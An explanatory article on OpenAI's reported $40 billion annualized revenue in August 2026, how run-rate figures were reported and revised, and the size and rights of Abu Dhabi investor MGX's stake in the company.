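# Middle Eastern investors' stakes in OpenAI and the $40 billion revenue figure of August 2026

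## What did Bloomberg report about OpenAI and Gulf investors in August 2026?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, sells subscriptions to the chatbot, charges businesses to use its AI models, and offers agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) such as Codex, which writes software. It has recently sold advertising too. Its shares are not yet listed on a stock exchange, so outside investors have to buy stakes through private deals. Investors with government money from the Persian Gulf have done so. The most prominent is MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor established in 2024 with the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners.

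In August 2026 the financial news service Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, about twice the level at the end of 2025. Days later a second item, on the Middle East, presented the figure as an indicator for Gulf funds with long-term investments in AI, at a time when their home countries were bearing the costs of a regional war. The two items need separate treatment because many outlets relayed the first and agree on its substance, while the only evidence for the second is one article in Russian.

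### The revenue report of 13 August

Bloomberg's headline, as quoted by Fortune (2026), was "OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion Ahead of IPO". (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange.) The figure came from anonymous people familiar with OpenAI's performance, and OpenAI declined to comment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). No named OpenAI official had confirmed the figure, but Greg Brockman, the company's co-founder and president, said in an internal announcement that the run rate had grown more than 20% in July alone. The comparison with 2025 is better sourced, because OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had earlier put the rate at the end of that year above $20 billion, as Bao (鲍) noted in *冲刺IPO，OpenAI年化收入已达400亿美元*, a Chinese account of the Bloomberg report.

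Annualized revenue, also called "run rate", is the revenue of a recent short period, usually a month, scaled up to a year. A company that takes in $3.4 billion in July has an annualized revenue of about $41 billion, whatever it sold in January. For a fast-growing business, this figure can be far higher than a year's actual sales. Leaked audited statements put OpenAI's revenue for 2025 at $13.07 billion, with monthly revenue of nearly $2 billion by the end of the year, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount*. Twelve times that last month is nearly $24 billion, far more than the company had sold in any twelve months. Newsquawk's *OpenAI revenue run rate reached USD 40bln ahead of IPO*, a note for traders, warns that a run rate can make a company preparing to list look stronger than it is, because it extends one strong month or quarter over a whole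 year.

Bloomberg's headline put OpenAI's annualized revenue run rate already above $40 billion, and its sources were anonymous people, not OpenAI. Several outlets that repeated the figure made it sound like a forecast. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) put the $40 billion mark in the future and dropped the word "annualized" from the headline. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Projects $40 Billion in Annualized Revenue as IPO Nears, Accelerating Growth* presented the number as the company's own projection. The difference matters to anyone who wants to check the claim later, because a run rate is based on the previous month's revenue rather than a prediction about next year's.

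OpenAI's annualized revenue of a little over $40 billion in August 2026 was perhaps less surprising than the coverage suggested. The research group Epoch AI had put it at $2 billion at the end of 2023 and $13 billion in August 2025, a growth rate of 3.2 times a year. The August 2026 figure was roughly three times that of a year earlier, about where the old trend would have put it, though sustaining that trend at this size is still remarkable. Bloomberg's sources credited AI coding software in particular, along with subscriptions and the new advertising business. According to press reports collected in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026), annualized revenue rose to nearly $50 billion in September and was expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

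The August report also compared OpenAI with Anthropic, which had announced a run rate above $47 billion in May, but warned that the two companies may not calculate the figure the same way. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) cited another Bloomberg report that put Anthropic's run rate above $65 billion by 17 August. OpenAI shareholders could therefore read in the same week that the company's revenue rate had doubled and that it had fallen behind Anthropic's.

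The Emirati news site 24.ae reported the $40 billion figure in Arabic in mid-August, in *إيرادات "OpenAI" تتجاوز 40 مليار دولار مع اقتراب الطرح العام*. It described the figure much as the American outlets had, as a boost to OpenAI's plans to list on Wall Street.

### The Middle East item of 17 August

The angle on Gulf funds comes from the Russian business news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ), which published *OpenAI приносит $40 млрд* (2026) on Monday 17 August. It is the only full account of the Bloomberg item found so far, and Bloomberg's English original has not turned up. The account below paraphrases the Russian, because translating Prime's sentences back into English would produce words that Bloomberg may never have printed.

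The item describes OpenAI's results as an important indicator for regional investors who make long-term bets on AI. For those who have put billions into the field, the revenue figure is another encouraging sign of how well those bets may pay. The item also says that Gulf governments are spending heavily on data centers and the power supply to run them, that the boom has pushed up the cost of this infrastructure, and that the regional war has made the work harder. Funds therefore have to watch both the returns of AI companies and the rising cost of construction in their own countries. Prime adds that unnamed analysts advise investors to prepare for more volatility in markets tied to technology.

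Prime's whole article probably comes from Bloomberg, though Prime credits Bloomberg by name only for the revenue figure. It attributes the remarks about regional funds to "the material", which most naturally means the same Bloomberg text but could mean another source. After OpenAI, the article covers a buyout of minority shareholders in Abu Dhabi Ports, a forecast of an oil shortage and two oil slicks, a mix that suggests a regional newsletter. Bloomberg publishes one, Mideast Money, in which Nair (2025), in *AI’s Road to Success May Be Built on Oil Wealth*, had introduced the theme of Gulf money behind AI almost a year earlier. The Gulf business newsletter The Daily Circuit, in *Qatar launches Egypt resort project + Oman works to contain oil slick*, also credited Bloomberg for its report on the slick off Oman and gave the same area for it as Prime, about 390 square kilometers. Prime's source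 may have been Mideast Money, but that is only a guess.

The bigger limitation is that, in Prime's account, the item names no fund that owns OpenAI shares and gives no stake size, purchase price or gain. It is therefore not evidence that any particular fund made money on OpenAI. The item does mention one Abu Dhabi state fund, L'imad Holding, but only in connection with two deals unrelated to OpenAI: the ports buyout and a plan L'imad had announced weeks earlier to take TAQA, a company worth $81 billion, private.

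Prime's headline ends with the Middle East counting its "profit" from AI, which goes further than the article's text. The $40 billion is OpenAI's revenue, and the company spends more than it earns. RTTNews reported continued heavy losses for 2025. Customers' payments to OpenAI also don't pass through to a fund in Abu Dhabi. At this stage, a shareholder can instead have a paper gain, which is a rise in the estimated value of an unsold holding.

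Plenty of independent evidence supports the half about costs at home. The largest example is Stargate UAE, the data center project in Abu Dhabi that G42 is building with OpenAI and other American and Japanese partners. In a June survey of Gulf spending on AI, Fortune (2026) put the cost of the whole campus at around $30 billion. The war of the United States and Israel with Iran began in February 2026 and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. Iranian strikes damaged Amazon's data centers in the UAE in March, and customers were still coping with disruptions in August, according to The Daily Circuit. A month after the Middle East item, OpenAI paused plans to lease a huge data center in the UAE, as Prime (ПРАЙМ) reported in *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), citing the Financial Times.

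OpenAI is both a company the funds own shares in and a partner in what their governments are building. If OpenAI decided to lease less in Abu Dhabi, it could protect its finances, and so the value of the funds' shares, while hurting the Emirati side of the construction project. The item as relayed leaves out this connection and treats returns as coming from abroad and costs as coming from home.

### Why Gulf states have this money

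A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. In the Gulf, the money comes mostly from oil and gas. When prices are high, a country with a small population and large reserves earns more than it can sensibly spend at home that year. Because the reserves are finite, a fund invests part of that income in shares, property and companies elsewhere, which should keep earning after the oil income ends. This also spreads risk, since a government that depends on oil loses income whenever the price falls. In a 2024 article on MGX's interest in OpenAI, NBC New York described the funds as investing on behalf of governments that had benefited from rising energy prices. *Saudi brothers mint billion-dollar fortune from AI boom* (El Chmouri and Sazonov, 2026) puts the combined size of the region's funds at about $4 trillion.

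AI companies need Gulf investors because very few others can invest several billion dollars in a company that loses money. The funds have their own reasons to want good news. Financial analysts sharply criticized them almost a decade ago for investing heavily in technology, according to Fortune's June survey, and they are hardly spending less now. Semafor reported that Qatar had launched a company called Qai with plans for a $20 billion joint venture in AI infrastructure, and that Gulf governments kept investing heavily even though most of the AI sector had struggled to make a profit. A revenue figure from OpenAI is one of the few pieces of hard evidence for judging whether their patience is justified.

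State ownership also explains why the Middle East item counts foreign shares and domestic data centers together. When a state-owned fund invests in OpenAI, the investment competes for oil money with the power plant its owner is also paying for near Abu Dhabi, and perhaps with repairs after an air strike. A private American investor in OpenAI doesn't face that tradeoff. The war has not necessarily ended the Gulf's advantages in AI; Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, argued in April that they persist.

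### How a stake in an unlisted company gets a price

OpenAI is not publicly listed, so its shares get a new price only when somebody buys them. Its valuation is the price per share that buyer and seller agree on, multiplied by the total number of shares, and revenue is just one factor in that negotiation. Early in 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Middle Eastern investors, including state-backed Abu Dhabi funds, to seek close to $50 billion at a valuation between $750 billion and $830 billion, according to MENA TECH's *OpenAI boss targets the Gulf for a $50 billion funding round*. MENA Startup Digest's *UAE’s MGX Joins OpenAI in Historic $122 Billion Funding Round* reported that the round that closed in March raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, with MGX as one of several co-leaders.

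In a funding round like that one, the company issues new shares and keeps the cash, so existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of the company. This is called dilution. For example, International Business Times' *OpenAI Nears $30 Billion Funding Round* (2026) describes an October proposal to raise $30 billion at a pre-money valuation (the company's value before the new cash arrives) of $1.25 trillion. Adding the cash gives a post-money valuation of $1.28 trillion, so the new investors would own 30/1,280 of the company, or about 2.3%. A fund that had held exactly 1% and bought nothing would drop to about 0.98%, but its holding would still be worth $12.5 billion because the company would have $30 billion more in cash. Dilution reduces an owner's percentage and voting weight, but it reduces the value of the holding only if the company sells the new shares too cheaply.

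In a secondary sale, by contrast, an existing owner, often an employee, sells shares to somebody else, and OpenAI receives nothing. The sale creates no new shares, so only the seller's percentage shrinks. In October 2025, employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in a secondary sale at a valuation of $500 billion, according to *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元！潜在IPO前夕再获强劲增长动能* (2026), from the Chinese finance site JRJ (金融界). TRENDS MENA, in an article from the news agency AFP, listed MGX among the reported investors. "MGX invested in OpenAI" can therefore mean that MGX paid OpenAI or that it paid OpenAI's staff, so the amount a fund spent on shares is a poor guide to how much capital the company received from it.

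According to JRJ, OpenAI was buying back $7 billion of shares from current and former employees in August 2026, this time with its own cash instead of outside investors' money. The deal valued the company at $852 billion, the same as in March. So when the $40 billion revenue figure came out, the Gulf funds had better news about their holdings, but the most recent price for OpenAI's shares had not changed since the spring.

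## What does the $40 billion figure measure, and did it hold up?

OpenAI took in $10 billion between July and September 2026, a pace of $40 billion a year. The August figure has therefore held up, and far better than the $70 billion that Axios reported in September. But it measured the annual pace of sales in the middle of a summer when they were growing very fast. Revenue for 2026 as a whole will probably be lower, at about $35 billion. OpenAI took in $22.4 billion in the first three quarters, and would add about $12.5 billion in the fourth at the $50 billion annual pace that the press reported for both September and November.

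### From $2 billion a month to $3.3 billion

Forty billion dollars a year is $3.3 billion a month. In March OpenAI put its revenue at $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, so the pace rose by at least 67% in under five months, as Benzinga noted in *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. Forty billion dollars is also three times OpenAI's actual sales in 2025, but the March figure is a better comparison because it is also a run rate.

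December 2025 is a fairer starting point. Monthly revenue was nearly $2 billion by then, according to the leaked accounts, which would make the August figure about 70% higher rather than double, as the headlines had it. The December figure also means that monthly revenue barely changed between then and March.

The quarterly results are consistent with this. On 18 August, the day after the Middle East item, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had told its investors it had revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, a rise of 18%. According to *OpenAI第二季度营收67亿美元 增速18%远不及对手Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's report by Ifeng (凤凰网), some shareholders were disappointed because they had hoped to see OpenAI gaining on its rival Anthropic, whose revenue had more than doubled in the same quarter.

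Four times $6.7 billion is $26.8 billion a year, a third less than the figure Bloomberg had published five days earlier. Both numbers can be right only if most of the growth came after June, and two statements by OpenAI's managers suggest that it did. Greg Brockman announced that the run rate rose more than 20% in July. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told a staff meeting in late July that the month had added more annualized revenue than the entire second quarter. CNBC obtained part of the transcript, which Zhao (赵) summarized in *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话：7月一个月顶过整个二季度*.

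Friar's remark is consistent with the other figures. OpenAI later told investors that its run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September, and Friar said it had grown 70% since the end of June. Those figures imply a run rate of about $29 billion at the end of June. It therefore rose by roughly $5 billion in the second quarter, from $24 billion in March, while 20% growth in July would have added nearly $6 billion.

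### Why the growth came late

In April the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed revenue targets and that Friar feared the company might not earn enough to pay for its data center contracts. Friar and the chief executive, Sam Altman, called the report "ridiculous" in a joint statement (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI CFO reportedly at odds with Sam Altman over missed revenue target*). In early November Brockman acknowledged that growth had slowed in the first half of the year. Brockman said it picked up after the June launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model, with help from its coding tools and ChatGPT Work, an application for office tasks (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

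A change in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft probably made OpenAI's second-quarter growth look somewhat weaker than it was. OpenAI used to receive money when Microsoft sold its models to customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Those payments stopped around April, when the companies revised their agreement, according to a report in The Information that Dina relayed. If so, first-quarter revenue includes the payments and second-quarter revenue mostly does not, so the rest of the business must have grown by more than 18%. Calculating how much more would require knowing the size of the payments.

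Coding mattered because OpenAI had trailed Anthropic in it, as OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, admitted at the July staff meeting. Taylor also argued that heavy users of Anthropic's Claude Code faced such large bills that they had begun to look for alternatives, Zhao reported. OpenAI gave them another reason by cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, while leaving Sol's price unchanged.

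Early evidence suggested that the price cuts raised revenue, though they were deep enough that they could easily have reduced it. Analysts at the bank TD Cowen studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and found that use of Luna rose about 14-fold after the cuts and use of Terra about fivefold. They estimated that revenue there rose 34% for Luna and 45% for Terra compared with the previous week, according to Benzinga. These estimates are hard to reconcile, since 14 times the usage at a fifth of the price should have nearly tripled Luna's revenue. OpenRouter is also only one sales channel. Still, OpenAI's total revenue rose quickly in the two months after the cuts, so the cuts can't have hurt it much.

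Most of the new revenue came from businesses. They accounted for more than 40% of revenue in March, and Zhao (赵), in *二季度收入仅增18%！OpenAI“暴雷”，远低于Anthropic*, reported in August that OpenAI expected them to pass half by the end of the year. By November, Brockman was saying that enterprise customers already brought in the majority, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. This fits OpenAI's statement that its enterprise run rate doubled in the third quarter. If businesses made up 45% of a $29 billion run rate in June, doubling would take them from $13 billion to $26 billion, just over half of September's $50 billion. They would then account for almost two-thirds of the quarter's growth.

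Advertising, which Bloomberg's sources in August also credited for the growth, was still a small source of revenue. OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in February, and at the end of August it put its advertising revenue at $1 billion a year. That is 2.5% of $40 billion, and at most a sixteenth of the increase since March.

### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios exclusive, that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. People familiar with the company's finances said it had grown more than 70% since the start of July. Sales to businesses had more than doubled over the same period, and the consumer side had added more revenue in three months than in all of 2025. For both this figure and Bloomberg's $40 billion to be right, revenue would have to have grown about 75% in less than seven weeks.

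The correction came on 8 October, when the Financial Times reported that the run rate had been approaching $50 billion at the end of September, about $20 billion less than the nearly $70 billion reported within the previous ten days. Shares in AI companies fell that day, according to the technology site SiliconANGLE. The next day Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was telling investors in its new funding round to expect $70 billion or more by the end of the year.

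Most outlets attributed the $20 billion gap to the difference between gross and net revenue. Gross revenue counts everything customers pay for a company's models through cloud partners, such as Amazon and Google, while net revenue counts only what the company keeps. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives an example from the accounting professor Francine McKenna. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. American accounting rules allow both methods, because the right one depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product.

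Investors wanted to compare the two companies on equal terms, so somebody recalculated OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method and got $70 billion. Reports differ on who did it. Reuters, in an article KSL carried as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, reported that OpenAI itself had indicated the $70 billion figure to investors at a separate event. A source told CNN that the figure had not come from OpenAI, and the Financial Times attributed it to OpenAI's investors. The Information traced it to a single unnamed investor's estimate, made after Friar's statement about 70% growth, and added that OpenAI had not disputed the earlier reports, according to Dina.

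The gross-and-net explanation also requires large sales through OpenAI's partners. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, according to the Reuters analysis in KSL's article. If OpenAI's partners kept a similar share and OpenAI counted the rest as revenue, the partners would have to sell $125 billion of its models a year to produce a $20 billion gap, which is implausible for a company of this size. The explanation can hold only if OpenAI leaves most of its partners' sales out of its revenue. Reuters did report that OpenAI excludes sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Even then, partners would have to sell at least $20 billion of OpenAI's models a year on top of the $50 billion that OpenAI counts, and OpenAI publishes no accounts that could confirm this.

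### Which revenue did the August figure count?

If Bloomberg's $40 billion was gross, comparing it with the later $50 billion would understate growth between August and September, because the two figures would measure different things. The timing of the reports makes it possible to test whether the $40 billion was gross. Spreading Friar's 70% growth evenly over the quarter gives a path from $29 billion at the end of June to $50 billion at the end of September. Applying the same growth to Axios's $70 billion gives a second path, from about $41 billion to $70 billion.

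| Date in 2026 | Path ending at $50 billion | Path ending at $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| End of June | $29 billion | $41 billion |
| End of July | $35 billion | $49 billion |
| 13 August (Bloomberg's report) | $38 billion | $53 billion |
| End of September | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Bloomberg's "more than $40 billion" is close to the first path and far from the second. If its sources had used the same method as the $70 billion figure, they would have given roughly $50 billion by then. The second path's starting point of $41 billion is close to the August figure, but it dates from the beginning of July, before the run rate rose by more than a fifth in a month.

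OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion supports the lower path, which adds up to about $9.7 billion for the quarter, over the higher one, which adds up to more than $13 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported the result on 10 November. Bloomberg's report, carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), added that revenue was nearly three times its level a year earlier. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI also repeated the $50 billion figure for September on an investor call that day. So the August figure was roughly net, perhaps a little high.

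The excess may come from payments OpenAI used to receive when Microsoft sold its models through Azure. A person with knowledge of the August figure told The Information that it included this money. A run rate based on July's revenue shouldn't include payments that ended around April, but OpenAI may still have been using an older definition and adding an estimate for the lost payments. The August figure exceeds the lower path by at least $2 billion if it describes mid-August and at least $5 billion if it describes the end of July. Either gap would leave room for the Azure money, but nobody has published the amount.

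Those sums suggest that the $70 billion may have had nothing to do with cloud sales. An investor who knew the August figure of $40 billion and heard Friar speak of 70% growth could have multiplied $40 billion by 1.7 to get $68 billion, or "nearly $70 billion". That would have mistakenly counted July's growth twice, because the August figure already included it. The Information's account of one investor's estimate fits this explanation well, though it doesn't say how the investor arrived at the number. The double counting is only a conjecture, because several outlets' sources said that somebody had deliberately adjusted OpenAI's revenue for comparison with Anthropic. But it would explain why the supposed gross revenue for the start of July was almost equal to the figure reported in August.

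Deutscher reports September's $50 billion as a 77% rise on the year before. But quarterly revenue had nearly tripled over that year, so 77% makes sense only as growth since June. That would put the figure for the end of June at $28 billion instead of $29 billion, which doesn't change anything important in the table.

How OpenAI calculates its run rate is still uncertain. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes a mixed method that adds the money from active subscriptions in a given period to a yearly projection of paid usage based on recent data. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Fortune. Forlini (2026), in Fortune's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, pointed out that companies may annualize revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day. The choice matters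 a lot for a business growing by 20% a month. On the lower path, annualizing all of July gives about $32 billion, while annualizing its last day gives $35 billion.

### A flat autumn

The Wall Street Journal reported in early December, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectation. Forlini relayed the report on 4 December. A 20% shortfall implies that OpenAI had planned for about $62.5 billion. Steady growth from $50 billion at the end of September to the year-end target of $70 billion would have reached almost exactly that level by the end of November, so the target seems to use the same definition as the $50 billion figure. To meet it, OpenAI would need to increase annualized revenue by 40% in December.

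The Journal's sources blamed the slowdown at least partly on GPT-6.2, a new generation of models that OpenAI launched on 17 November to a poor reception. That launch came too late to explain a flat October, as did Google's newest model, which came out in late November and soon began taking market share. Competition from Anthropic, which was already strong among business customers, may be part of the explanation. OpenAI told Fortune that it was growing rapidly and that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter, but that was before the slowdown.

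A billing error may have made November look slightly weaker than it was. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* cites a post by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who wrote on 25 November that the company had mistakenly discounted most users' GPT-6.2 usage since the launch. After the correction, subscribers would reach their limits 40% faster on the Astra version and 25% faster on Sol. Some will have to buy more credits or a more expensive plan, which should raise December's revenue. But the error lasted only about a week and affected only the newest models, so it is unlikely to explain much of a shortfall of more than $12 billion a year.

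OpenAI's quarterly revenue can keep rising for a while even after monthly revenue stops growing. If revenue held at an annual rate of $50 billion, the fourth quarter would bring in $12.5 billion, 25% more than the third. All of that increase would come from growth that had happened by the end of September.

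## What does Abu Dhabi's MGX own in OpenAI, and what rights come with it?

MGX bought OpenAI shares at least four times between October 2024 and March 2026, and bought more in November. Neither company disclosed the size of MGX's stake when announcing these deals. Based on the known sizes of the first four deals, MGX owned at most about 6% of OpenAI in March, and probably much less. There is no public evidence that MGX has a seat on OpenAI's board, and a stake of that size would be too small to control the company.

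### Whose money MGX invests

Abu Dhabi came up with the idea for MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT set off a worldwide AI race, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). The emirate's council for AI and advanced technology set up the firm in March 2024. Its founding partners were G42 and Mubadala, which has $385 billion. The chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of the country's president.

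The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026) calls MGX a private investment firm, while Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) calls it a sovereign wealth fund. The difference mattered little until 2026, when Abu Dhabi, which had supplied the money itself, turned to outside investors for the first time, as The Next Web's *MGX raises a $50bn AI fund and is already spending it* explains.

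On 1 July MGX announced that it had raised $49 billion for Fund I, $4 billion more than its target. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* describes the sum as commitments, which are promises to pay when the manager asks for the money. MGX said only that the investors came from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, listed sovereign wealth funds from the region, pension funds from around the world and other large institutions.

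The reports on Fund I, which had invested in 14 companies by July, don't settle whether OpenAI is one of them or whether MGX bought its OpenAI shares with its own money. The answer could differ from one purchase to the next. Any gain on shares MGX bought with its own money stays in Abu Dhabi, but part of any gain on shares held by the fund belongs to foreign pension funds and other governments, so "Abu Dhabi's stake in OpenAI" may be the wrong description.

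### The purchases up to March 2026

The evidence for MGX's purchases has become firmer over time. OpenAI did not name its investors when it raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, but Bloomberg reported that MGX took part, according to Fortune (2024). Arabian Business' *Abu Dhabi’s MGX participates in OpenAI’s record $6.6 billion fundraise* called MGX a significant investor but gave no amount.

MGX took part in the $40 billion round of 2025, which the Japanese technology investor SoftBank led. In a statement about an MGX board meeting, the Abu Dhabi Media Office (2025) announced "an additional major investment in OpenAI" at the round's $300 billion valuation. The word "additional" also amounts to official confirmation of an earlier purchase. Two press reports that list investors in the round omit MGX. *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value* (Ghaffary, 2025) lists Microsoft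 and three investment firms alongside SoftBank. Invezz's *OpenAI raises $8.3B as AI demand grows*, which covers another $8.3 billion that arrived that August, names 13 investors.

MGX probably joined that round in the summer. In June, OpenAI was discussing the next installment with MGX and two other investors, each of which could invest at least hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI Has Discussed Raising Money From Saudi Arabia, Indian Investors*.

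The Circuit's *OpenAI surges to $500 billion valuation in share sale* reported that MGX bought shares from OpenAI's staff in October 2025. Inc. Arabia names four other buyers: Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer and T. Rowe Price. OpenAI had authorized sales of up to $10.3 billion, but current and former employees sold about two-thirds of that.

OpenAI (2026) named MGX as a co-leader of its March 2026 round, but MGX and four American investment firms co-led only a portion of about $10 billion, out of a total of $122 billion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank put in $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) had described the $10 billion portion a week earlier.

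| Date | Kind of deal | Valuation | Size of deal | Upper bound on MGX's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | New shares | $157 billion | $6.6 billion | $3.5 billion |
| April to December 2025 | New shares | $300 billion | $41 billion | $8.2 billion |
| October 2025 | Secondary sale by staff | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | $6.6 billion |
| March 2026 | New shares, with MGX as a co-leader | $852 billion | $122 billion | $9 billion |

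The last column contains calculated limits, because nobody has disclosed what MGX actually paid in any of the four deals. (The $40 billion round of 2025 ended up at $41 billion.)

### How large the stake can be

Each upper bound is the deal's total minus the other investors' publicly known payments. In October 2024 Thrive paid about $1.25 billion and SoftBank about $500 million, according to Arabian Business. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in funds at $157-billion valuation* (2024) adds about $750 million from Microsoft, $350 million from Tiger Global and at least $250 million from Altimeter. Subtracting these from the $6.6 billion total leaves at most about $3.5 billion for MGX and all the other investors, including Nvidia and Fidelity.

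For the 2025 round, SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) puts the other investors' total at $11 billion. Dragoneer contributed $2.8 billion of that, according to Invezz, so MGX could have invested at most $8.2 billion. No buyer's share of the staff sale is public, so the only upper limit on MGX's purchase there is the size of the whole sale. In March 2026, OpenAI raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks. That leaves less than $9 billion of the $12 billion not supplied by the three big companies, which is the most MGX could have invested.

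The four limits add up to about $27 billion. To convert them into a percentage, we divide each by OpenAI's valuation at the time and then allow for dilution. For example, $3.5 billion would have bought 2.2% of OpenAI in October 2024. The rounds of 2025 and March 2026 each gave about 14% of the company to buyers of new shares, which would have cut that 2.2% to about 1.6%. The same calculation gives at most 2.3% for the 2025 round, 1.1% for the staff sale and 1.1% for March 2026, so all four together come to at most about 6%. This assumes that OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 treated earlier investors in proportion to their holdings.

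MGX must own less than 6%, because it would reach that figure only if it had bought everything that can't be traced to another investor, and other investors took part in every deal. Two reasonable assumptions lower the limit further. MGX probably paid less than Thrive, which led the 2024 round. Dragoneer was the largest investor in the August 2025 installment, so MGX paid less than $2.8 billion if it joined. Under these assumptions, MGX spent less than $20 billion in total and owned less than 4% in March 2026. That limit is still generous because it assumes MGX bought all the shares in the staff sale.

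The only published percentage comes from *The $852B Cap Table Mess* (2026), an anonymous website billed as a leaked list of OpenAI's owners. It lists MGX's stake as 0.69%, supposedly bought for about $1.5 billion. The true figure could be close to that, but the website is poor evidence for it. It dates the stake to 2024 and omits the later purchases.

Its two numbers, $1.5 billion and 0.69%, are also consistent only if those purchases never happened. A single $1.5 billion investment in October 2024 would have bought 0.96% of the company, which dilution would have reduced to about 0.7% by March 2026. If MGX instead spread the $1.5 billion over all four deals, it paid higher prices for most of its shares and should own less than 0.69%. If the $1.5 billion covers only the first deal, MGX invested more than the investor that led the round, and the percentage omits its later shares.

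The website's figure for Microsoft, 26.8% after the March round, has a similar problem. Microsoft owned about 27% in October 2025, and the March round should have diluted that to roughly 23%. To stay near 27%, Microsoft would have had to buy some $30 billion of new shares, far more than it could have bought in that round.

### A separate stake in Stargate

MGX is also a founding investor in Stargate, a data center venture separate from Stargate UAE. SoftBank Group's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement with OpenAI, announced a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centers for OpenAI in the United States. The company's first equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the software company Oracle and MGX.

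OpenAI and SoftBank were each to commit $19 billion to Stargate and hold about 40% of it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, SoftBank each commit $19 billion to Stargate AI data center*, which cited The Information. That would leave about 20% for Oracle, MGX and any later investors. Data Center Dynamics reported that Oracle and MGX were expected to put in $7 billion between them, so MGX's planned contribution must have been smaller than that. These were plans at the January 2025 launch, and they don't show how much MGX has paid since.

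A share of Stargate is a claim on data centers and on what OpenAI pays to use them, after lenders are paid. It leaves MGX's percentage of OpenAI unchanged but adds to MGX's risk, because OpenAI is Stargate's main customer. If OpenAI ran short of money, both investments would lose value.

### Who controls OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Fortune (2025) reported that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control. The foundation owns only about a quarter of the company, but it appoints the directors. Microsoft owned slightly more, roughly 27% according to OpenAI, and SoftBank owned about 11% by the end of the year. Neither controls OpenAI, and MGX, with a few percent at most, has even less chance of outvoting the foundation.

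OpenAI also agreed on a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) that set conditions under which the state would not object to the restructuring. This gives a state official a documented say in how OpenAI is run. There is no public evidence that MGX has such a say, or that it has a director, a board observer or special voting rights.

Information rights are harder to rule out. Large investors in unlisted companies often negotiate for regular accounts, and these agreements are usually private. In August 2026 OpenAI told its investors its quarterly revenue, and in November it held a call for them, so MGX presumably learns at least that much. It is unknown whether MGX also sees product plans or safety tests.

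In 2024 OpenAI discussed making Apple a board observer as part of the partnership that put ChatGPT on Apple's devices, but the plan was dropped, the Los Angeles Times reported. Apple did not invest in OpenAI's funding round that year. Abu Dhabi also has a commercial partnership with OpenAI, through G42 and Stargate UAE, and that project probably gives the emirate more opportunities to influence OpenAI than MGX's shares do.

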